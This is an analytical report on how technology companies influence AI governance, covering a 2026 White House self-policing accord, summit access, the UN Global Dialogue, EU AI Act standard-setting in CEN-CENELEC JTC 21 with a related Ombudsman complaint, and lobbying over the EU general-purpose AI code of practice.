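The industry was divided at the time. According to an earlier report, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for leading firms to slow down, while Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the fear of runaway AI. The draft thus came from the less worried side. The lunch guests named in the report were all executives or senior politicians. Two of the executives, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, came from companies that did not sign.

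Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The Accord creates no legal duties, though its text says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that companies were already taking or had already promised some of the steps. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told them that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the Accord balanced regulation with room for innovation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only a start, while the president's adviser David Sacks declared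 that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The original text had no timetable, but on 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force met the six companies and the White House announced dates. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board oversight is weaker. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

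In principle, the Accord fills a gap in the Seoul frameworks, since seven of the twelve that SaferAI assessed scored zero on the involvement of internal audit. The Accord's weakness is that each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board.

There is better evidence here than for any of the four summits that a company had access to the deciding stage and changed the text. It's less clear that this left the public worse off. That depends on what the government would otherwise have done, and on the day of the signing Trump said that he would never stifle the technology's growth. Without Zuckerberg's draft, there might have been a stricter text or no text at all.

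### The dispute over company presence

Critics say that the summits give companies more prominence than the people AI affects. Hickok and colleagues write that the summits often resemble trade shows more than governance forums, and that hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but largely exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. Hickok and colleagues work for the Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with human rights groups and academics, and for a research centre at National Law University Delhi. Both organisations would gain from a larger role for outside groups, but their complaint about the day of Modi's speech is specific.

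That complaint is about access to the stage where decisions are made, which counting attendees would not measure. Academic and civil-society bodies outnumbered industry bodies at Bletchley, yet Hickok and colleagues describe civil-society participation there as limited.

The evidence that companies set the agenda is weaker. The first three summits concentrated on the risks of the most advanced models, safety research and AI in the public interest. India moved the focus to the needs of poorer countries and wider access to AI. This suggests that the host's priorities matter a good deal. Companies may influence those priorities in private, but Hickok and colleagues do not trace any agenda item to a company.

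The organisers argue that the firms that build AI systems have to take part in making them safe. The British government says in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* that developers play an important role in addressing the risks, and that publishing their policies lets others see how they carry out their voluntary commitments. Nobody else can make a promise on a company's behalf, and in 2023 British officials who wanted to test a model before release needed the developer's agreement.

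This is a good reason for companies to be present when they make pledges. It doesn't justify leaving civil society out then, or having executives present when heads of government meet. It is also a weaker reason once a legislature acts, because California, for example, can require a safety framework from a large developer that did not attend the Seoul summit.

### The UN Global Dialogue and the 2027 Geneva summit

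The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has written rules on who may attend. The General Assembly set it up under resolution 79/325, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations says a second session will follow in New York in May 2027. All 193 member states may take part. The UN registration page for the first session listed four categories: government, private sector, academia and others. A company could therefore apply under its own name, whereas at a COP it would have to apply through a trade association.

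According to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, participants from outside government needed accreditation and registration, and nobody could attend purely as a private individual. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* warns that arrangements may differ between sessions and that a place at one does not guarantee a place at another. It adds that organisations could send written submissions before the 2026 meeting.

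Companies and other outside groups could also offer to co-chair the Dialogue's thematic discussions. The Dialogue's two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, invited offers from stakeholders as well as governments, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. The draft programme published by UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, combined a plenary for all participants with a high-level segment reserved for governments. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that technology companies were among the participants when the meeting opened.

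The Geneva summit of June 2027 is part of the series that began at Bletchley, and the Dialogue's rules do not apply to it. Hickok and colleagues point out that these summits have no secretariat, no common framework and no defined process for including outside contributions in the final text. Each host has so far decided whom to admit and to which sessions, so Switzerland will decide for Geneva.

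## Who writes the European technical standards for AI

A company that wants a say in the AI Act's harmonised standards can join a national standards body, pay the membership fee and ask to send an employee to the committee that drafts the text. It doesn't need an invitation from a host government or a badge from a delegation. Its staff can help write rules that later have legal effect for a whole industry.

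### From request to Official Journal

The process starts with a request from the European Commission under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation. The Commission sent its AI request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, and issued an amended version in 2025. The request concerns the requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission left out ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, reports that this was because American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand at ETSI.

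CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, send its experts. Each has a "mirror committee" that follows the European work and agrees the country's position. Companies sit on these committees alongside academics and, occasionally, NGOs.

JTC 21's working groups draft the standards, and the experts in them represent themselves and their employers rather than their countries. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a draft often starts as an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company can submit its existing internal policy on the subject, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change.

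Working groups decide by consensus, which favours people with the time to submit text and answer comments. This group may be small. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work in practice and at most five wrote the standards.

Once a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest can comment through a national body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote, and company employees on a mirror committee help decide how their country votes. Four European organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers have a legal right to take part, and the EU helps to fund them, but they have no vote.

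The Commission follows this work through officials registered as observers. There were seven in early 2026, five of them from the AI Office. They can attend plenaries and working groups, explain what the Act requires, comment on drafts and point out early any faults that would stop the Commission from accepting a standard, but they can't vote and don't draft. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content if the standards bodies have followed EU law in developing it and the content meets the Act's requirements.

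The Commission has more power at the end, when it can refuse to cite the standard in the Official Journal. This power is strong but awkward to use, because a refusal comes after years of work and leaves companies without the standard they were waiting for.

To avoid late surprises, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The final review will use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other things, the checklist requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests to be reproducible. Officials will do this review themselves, whereas for earlier standards the Commission used the consultancy EY, which also has staff on JTC 21. Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object,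 and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

The standards are late. The Commission had wanted them in 2025, but in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that it had not yet cited any standard written for the AI Act and had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delay. It was considering guidance to fill the gap. It had no plans then for common specifications, the substitute rules that Article 41 of the Act allows it to adopt, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The Act itself has also been changing. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval in June to changes that streamline some of the AI rules.

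### The make-up of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and included people whose profiles mentioned the committee or whose involvement was clear from other people's posts. It added a few more from other online material, such as conference speaker profiles, for a total of 143 names.

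| Affiliation | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Outside these four groups | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the list. Nearly a quarter worked for American firms, which were more likely to have several. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. Euronews (2025) gives at least three for Google, but that count seems to include two people who had recently left the company. Huawei had four.

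The list relies on what people say about themselves online, and the researchers could not confirm every name. Consultants may be more likely than civil servants to mention JTC 21, because they have a commercial reason to advertise committee work, though the researchers see no reason to expect such differences between kinds of member.

The list is also incomplete. The European Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200 in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), so the researchers found at most about 70% of them. If none of the missing experts worked for a company or consultancy, the industry share would fall from 55% to under 40%. The count therefore can't establish an industry majority by itself, but the Commission acknowledged in the same document that industry still made up the majority of participants.

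A year later, by contrast, the Commission said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. The membership may have changed in the meantime, but how experts were classified could also explain much of the difference. If all 29 people outside the four groups in the table had no ties to industry, the non-industry share of Corporate Europe Observatory's list would be 45%. Counting the 24 consultants as independents would raise it to 62%. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how it classified consultants or how many experts answered.

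Better figures exist for some of the mirror committees, because a few national bodies publish their membership. Industry has more than half the seats on the French and British committees, and 30 of the 52 on the Dutch one. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 4% from civil society on the French committee, and two of the 89 members of the British committee come from civil society. The British standards body still takes part despite Brexit. These figures matter more for the vote than the LinkedIn list, because the mirror committees settle national positions.

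### Why some companies can send teams

Corporate Europe Observatory also interviewed more than ten people active in AI standard-setting. Their main explanation for the large corporate teams is that a company can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, called this a business-oriented model, in which members pay a fee and can then ask to join the national delegation. A small German firm might have one person at DIN, while Google can have people in several countries.

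Some interviewees said large companies also pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. At a JTC 21 meeting, participants hear only a speaker's name and country, and consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they represent. One expert described people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they had the same line manager. Dornier had also seen experts from different countries who worked for the same company defend each other's comments.

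For smaller organisations, the main obstacles are time and money. Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel costs. One person from a non-profit organisation waited nine months for access to documents. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents workers in the process, said that collecting feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job. Even so, the civil-society experts who attend told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts.

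Several of these accounts are anonymous, and a campaign group chose whom to interview. Nobody outside JTC 21 can check the accounts against attendance records or minutes. But Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair at the time, agreed on the record that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, even when non-profits mobilise everything they can.

Microsoft employees also regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed, but one expert said that a delegate can influence a discussion by abstaining in a certain way or asking a question at the right moment. In February 2024 JTC 21 held a plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. The Commission said that the national body hosting a plenary chooses the venue, and that the meeting after Dublin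 took place at a university in Bath. Hosting a meeting probably earns a company some goodwill, but there is no evidence that it changed a draft.

### Drafts that start at the international level

Some JTC 21 standards take much of their text from ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies. A progress chart published by CEN and CENELEC showed that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO and IEC standards. Interviewees said that large technology companies are even more dominant at the international level. The organisations that represent European consumers and workers have no automatic right to attend the international meetings.

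The clearest dispute was over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI work. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee described a big push from the United States and large technology companies to use it for the AI Act's quality-management requirement. Other experts objected that the standard covers organisations, while the Act covers products. They also objected to the international definition of risk, which would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against lost profit.

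JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission also assessed the standard and ruled it unsuitable for this part of the Act. The companies therefore seem to have lost on the main point, but the argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay, though they offered no documents to support this.

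### What the Commission and the standards bodies reply

The Commission's main defence is that writing technical standards requires people who know how AI systems work, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It also says that far more experts in law and fundamental rights take part than for other product-safety rules. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This is a strong point, because the leader of a working group can do much to determine what counts as consensus. The European consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. The environmental organisation ECOS seems only to monitor the work.

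These organisations get public money, but it has to cover all their standards work, not only AI. The Commission provides an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC.

CEN and CENELEC say they have done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, citing a JTC 21 website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. However, an issue of that newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), includes a notice that all ongoing projects are confidential and that readers should contact their national standards body for details.

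### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the European Commission to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The case (1974/2025/MIK) drew on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), is the building-materials case that made harmonised standards part of EU law. The Court also said that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and confirm that final drafts comply with the law before publishing a reference to them. In the second, *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, and it had refused. A 2021 ruling upheld the refusal, but the Court of Justice overturned it because there was an overriding public interest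 in disclosure, as Euronews (2024) reported.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted this openness to apply to the drafting as well. It asked the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It suggested the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model.

The Commission had already rejected some of this in January 2025. It said a list of members and minutes of meetings existed, but that data protection and copyright prevented their release to the public. It added that anyone interested could apply to take part through a national body and see them that way, and that it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it".

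In May 2025, two months before its complaint, Corporate Europe Observatory also formally asked the Commission for documents showing the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied on 28 August that the department concerned did not receive agendas and minutes directly, and neither held nor had access to documents showing affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory did not request a review of this answer.

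The Commission later explained that the standards bodies' internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. An official could see that an expert came through the Irish standards body, but not whether that person worked for a university or for Microsoft. This is a serious gap for an institution that has to monitor the process in detail, even if its observers learn some affiliations in meetings. The statement about minutes is less convincing, because the Commission had said in January that the standards bodies upload minutes to the platform after each meeting, and five AI Office officials have access to JTC 21's folders there.

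European Ombudsman Anjinho opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the Commission's denial of responsibility seemed hard to reconcile with the case law. She sent the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21 members with their affiliations.

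In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission said that Corporate Europe Observatory had quoted its earlier statement incompletely, and that it fully recognised its duty to monitor the process and check the results. On transparency, it argued that a standard has no legal effect until it is finished and the Commission has cited it, so the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment does not cover drafts or minutes. It said it had to refuse access to these because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also refused to adopt the expert-group rules, saying that their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI providers.

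The commercial argument for withholding draft text is reasonable, since few people would buy a standard if they could read a nearly final version for free. It is a much weaker argument for withholding a list of committee members' employers. Data protection is a more relevant objection to publishing that list, but some national bodies already publish who sits on their committees.

The confidentiality rule is also narrower than Corporate Europe Observatory's account suggests. The group quotes the code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal others' identity or affiliation. The fuller text in the Commission's reply applies this to people who use meeting information that isn't in the official minutes, and it allows them to name others who have agreed. Still, one non-profit participant understood the rules so broadly that they would not discuss who was on the committee.

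On 30 April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission again. In the letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she accepted that the reply had clarified how officials monitor JTC 21 and what they had done to make it more inclusive, but said important questions about transparency remained unresolved. The Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

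Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the case summary, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, the standards would undergo a meaningful review before approval, and the Commission was working to increase civil society's part in the process. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use its means to get the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so, which the summary does not list. The headline of the announcement two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), mentions this request but not the finding.

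The decision clears the Commission of maladministration but does not cover CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies outside the Ombudsman's remit. The law that governs their relationship with the Commission may soon change, because the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the 2012 one. Adach (2026), writing for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal in October 2026 in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

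## How the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI was drafted

The AI Office had thirteen independent experts draft the code of practice. Everyone else could only comment on the drafts, whereas company employees can write parts of a harmonised standard. Model providers still had more contact with the drafters than other participants did, and they could refuse to sign the code because it is voluntary.

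### The experts and the timetable

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, nine months after the law entered into force. Article 56 lets the AI Office involve civil society, academics and other interested groups in the drafting but does not require it to. On 30 July 2024, the Office invited such groups to apply to take part. It also ran a public consultation, which received 427 submissions.

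The AI Office also appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs from the experts who had applied. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the chairs' own *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Office selected all thirteen for their expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests.

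The experts led four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models), how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should organise itself to manage it.

Sources usually put the number of participants in the process at about 1,000, but the counts vary. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives nearly 1,000 for the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024. *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a research note for the European Parliament by Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), gives nearly 1,400 for the first round of drafting. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl, counts organisations instead and finds that the AI Office approved nearly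 400.

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. Participants sent in 354 written responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. They had until 30 March, less than three weeks, to comment on the third. The experts then worked on the final text without publishing another draft, so for more than three months most participants had no official way of seeing how it was changing. The experts missed the May deadline, and the Commission published the code on 10 July.

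### Two ways to reach the drafters

Model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs in each drafting round, in addition to their places in the general meetings. The first workshop was on 23 October 2024, and the fourth round was in late March 2025. The Commission said this was because providers were the code's "main addressees".

Corporate Europe Observatory found that 15 of the invitees on a reported list, nearly half, were US companies. These included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some European developers, such as Mistral AI, were also on the list.

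Other participants attended the large online working-group meetings and plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through Slido, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Some participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Office sometimes avoided controversial questions. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said there was no chat function and that participants could react to speakers only with emojis. Anyone who wanted to speak had to apply for a slot, and the deadline sometimes passed before the Office had shared the document under discussion.

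Civil-society groups had one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told the groups then that only minor changes were still possible. Providers had already had several rounds of workshops, including some in October and January, when the text was easier to change.

The other groups also knew little about what happened in the provider workshops. The Commission said it was keeping those discussions transparent, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants never received the promised minutes. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

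Written comments were the most equal channel, because every participant could send them through the same survey. The chairs said feedback had led to substantial changes in each round. This is the best support for the Commission's position, and the other participants were not shut out. But a written comment gets no immediate reply, while in a workshop a company can find out which of its objections the chairs take seriously, answer their doubts and offer other wording. Writing good comments also takes staff, and many civil-society groups had only one or two people following the whole process.

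In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. This was true by number of organisations, since providers made up roughly a tenth of those approved. The rest were a mix of academics, publishers, small firms, large European companies and campaigners, and most of them could not discuss a draft with the chairs in a small meeting.

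Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any bias, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of workshops for providers only.

A better defence, which the Commission uses for JTC 21, is that companies know the technology and will have to apply the rules. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access. That explains why providers had workshops, but not why the others could not read the minutes or why civil society had no workshop until the last round.

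Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious claim about the final months. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, they wrote on 30 June that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a small number of leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz was a director at the Commission until he retired in 2025, so he may have been well placed to know. But they were writing an opinion piece and named neither the companies nor their source. Regnier's denial does not settle the matter either, because he made it two months earlier.

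If the claim is right, these companies could respond to wording that nobody else outside the official process had seen, at the stage when small changes were most likely to remain in the final text.

### The complaint about the contractors

The AI Office also hired a consortium to support the drafting, made up of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors handled communications, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting. Most participants relied on those questions and comments to reach the chairs, so a careless or slanted summary could have weakened their case without their knowledge.

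All three contractors had ties to model providers:

- **Wavestone** announced in 2023 that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working for the AI Office.
- **Intellera** has belonged since April 2024 to the consultancy Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.
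- **CEPS** counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

Under EU financial rules, the Commission must reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its ability to do the work impartially, and the Commission had asked bidders to declare any conflict. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion. He still thought the arrangement might be problematic from a democratic point of view. He considered the key questions to be whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them.

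The contractors did not clarify either point. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two did not respond. The case against the contractors rests on their commercial interests and the position they held. Corporate Europe Observatory gives no example of a contractor distorting or withholding a comment.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl filed a complaint with the European Ombudsman in June 2025, focusing on Wavestone and Intellera. They argued that the Commission should turn down any consultancy with a vested commercial interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

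No outcome of the complaint about the contractors seems to be public. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* describes the inquiry into AI standards among the year's key cases, but not this complaint. Anjinho also did not include it among the three ongoing AI inquiries she listed in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. The annual report covers only a selection of cases, so she may have rejected the complaint or closed it without publicity.

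Such a complaint can have an effect if it comes early enough. In a previous case, the Commission ended a contract with a competition law consultancy during the inquiry because people might see the result as biased, according to the European Ombudsman. The complaint about the code's contractors came five weeks before the Commission published the final text, when the contractors had probably done most of their work.

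### Two provisions, draft by draft

The successive drafts make it possible to compare what companies asked for with what they got. Two provisions are especially useful for this comparison because companies lobbied on them in detail. One is about discrimination by AI models, and the other is about copyright checks on training data that a provider gets from someone else.

| Version | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Third-party datasets |
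|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | A systemic risk | Copyright due diligence |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still a systemic risk, but the draft adds a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration" | Copyright due diligence |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Moved to the weaker category | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not on the list of risks that providers must always assess, but risks to fundamental rights must be considered | No separate measure |

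A model used to screen tenants or job applicants in many countries could treat an ethnic group unfairly on a large scale. The first draft therefore listed discrimination as a systemic risk, which providers of the most capable models would have had to assess and reduce. In its comments on the draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, asked the chairs to broaden the description of this risk by deleting "large-scale", because the term might lead providers to neglect small minorities. CDT also objected to the word "illegal", because it is unclear how anti-discrimination law applies to these models.

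Corporate Europe Observatory saw confidential papers that Google and Microsoft, which usually compete, had each sent to EU member states. Both companies argued in identical words that large-scale illegal discrimination should become an optional risk. The investigators concluded that the two companies had coordinated their positions, but the companies may instead have copied the wording from a trade association.

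The third draft changed the code so that a provider had to look at discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Van der Geest objected that providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

Corporate Europe Observatory dates the downgrading of discrimination to the third draft, but Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, date it to the second. The later date fits the lobby papers better, because the companies would have had no reason to ask for a change that the chairs had already made. The sources may disagree because the second draft introduced the two categories.

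The third draft closely matches the papers, but this does not prove that the papers caused the change. The chairs had a legal argument for the change, since the phrase about high-impact capabilities comes from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the chairs read this definition too narrowly. CDT points out that the Act refers to international approaches that treat bias and discrimination as risks, and argues that the draft made the code an outlier.

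Some of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act also protested that assessing several systemic risks had "suddenly become entirely voluntary" (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*). Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers were worried the EU was weakening its rules under pressure from US technology companies and the Trump administration.

The dispute over datasets was more heated. One person at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside testing was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. Model providers often train on collections of text or images that others have assembled, and these may contain pirated books. The first two drafts asked providers to do copyright due diligence on such collections. In their papers, Google and Microsoft complained that the copyright measures would make them prove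 they had complied, reversing the usual burden of proof.

The third draft replaced due diligence with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, had responded to the second draft by recommending that opt-outs and due diligence "should be subject to 'reasonable efforts'". The phrase is common in contracts and laws, so the chairs could have chosen it independently. But the paper shows that at least part of the industry had asked for this softening before it appeared.

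The European Commission described the third draft's copyright section as keeping the core measures in a simpler and clearer form. It did not mention that the duty on datasets had also become lighter. Providers now had to ask suppliers for information rather than check the data, so a provider that asked and got a vague answer might still have complied.

The unsigned paper also argued that the second draft's key performance indicators, which outsiders could have used to track a company's progress, would distract staff from safety work. The third draft contained no indicators, and the chairs told participants not to expect any in the final code. They said they had strengthened the reporting commitments instead.

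In the passages that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, Meta's paper calls the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation, but those passages don't show what Meta wanted on discrimination or datasets. Google and Microsoft also complained that the code went beyond the Act. The law firm Freshfields, which advises large companies, had also noted in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (December 2024) that the first draft introduced some obligations that were not in the Act.

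### What the final code kept, dropped and restored

The final code partly reversed the change on discrimination. Providers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Discrimination did not return to that list. However, providers must also search for other systemic risks, and must consider fundamental rights when they do. A provider has to address a risk of discrimination from its model only if it finds that the risk is systemic.

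The final code is weaker than the third draft on third-party datasets because it drops the measure covering them, leaving five copyright measures instead of six. This was a better result for the companies than the "reasonable efforts" the unsigned paper had proposed. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which covers all the data they use, but the code no longer requires them to ask where a purchased dataset came from.

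Rights-holders did better on the rules about model output. The third draft called for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output, while the final code calls for providers to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent it. The code also requires providers' web crawlers to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states which pages crawlers should not visit. Marcelin and Apraxine note that rights-holders think this file gives them too few options, because it was not designed for copyright, but have not agreed on a replacement.

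The industry also lost some arguments. Its unsigned paper opposed mandatory third-party risk assessments, but the final code requires independent outside evaluators for the most capable models, with some exceptions. According to Marcelin and Apraxine, some representatives of large technology companies still complained that the code went beyond the Act, while others welcomed the changes. Civil-society groups and rights-holders saw improvements but remained dissatisfied.

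A later dispute concerned the AI Act's requirement that providers keep up-to-date information on how much energy they use to develop a model. The unsigned paper had called detailed disclosure of energy use disproportionate and a security risk. A member of the European Parliament complained that the final code allowed exemptions that the Act did not, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) reports that she closed the inquiry in October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data.

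### The power to refuse

As with the summit pledges, companies could refuse to sign the code unless its wording changed, and the Commission wanted the largest providers to sign. If they had all refused, the AI Office would have had to assess separately how each company complied, and few companies would have used a text that took a year to draft.

Meta's chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign unless the text changed significantly, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part. About a week after these criticisms, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". One civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters would give companies enough to get them to sign, but not everything they wanted. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that officials had come to measure the code's success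 by the number of large technology companies that signed it, which made the threat of refusal more effective.

The US government added to the pressure. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies, and the government later sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code. Nemitz and Oueslati think that some companies also used their reluctance to sign as a way to show support for the US government.

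Other participants could make no comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders, which defends journalists, left the process in protest at the industry's influence over it. Its departure embarrassed the Commission but did not harm the code, which needs no signatures from NGOs. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, though one representative worried that staying would lend the process legitimacy.

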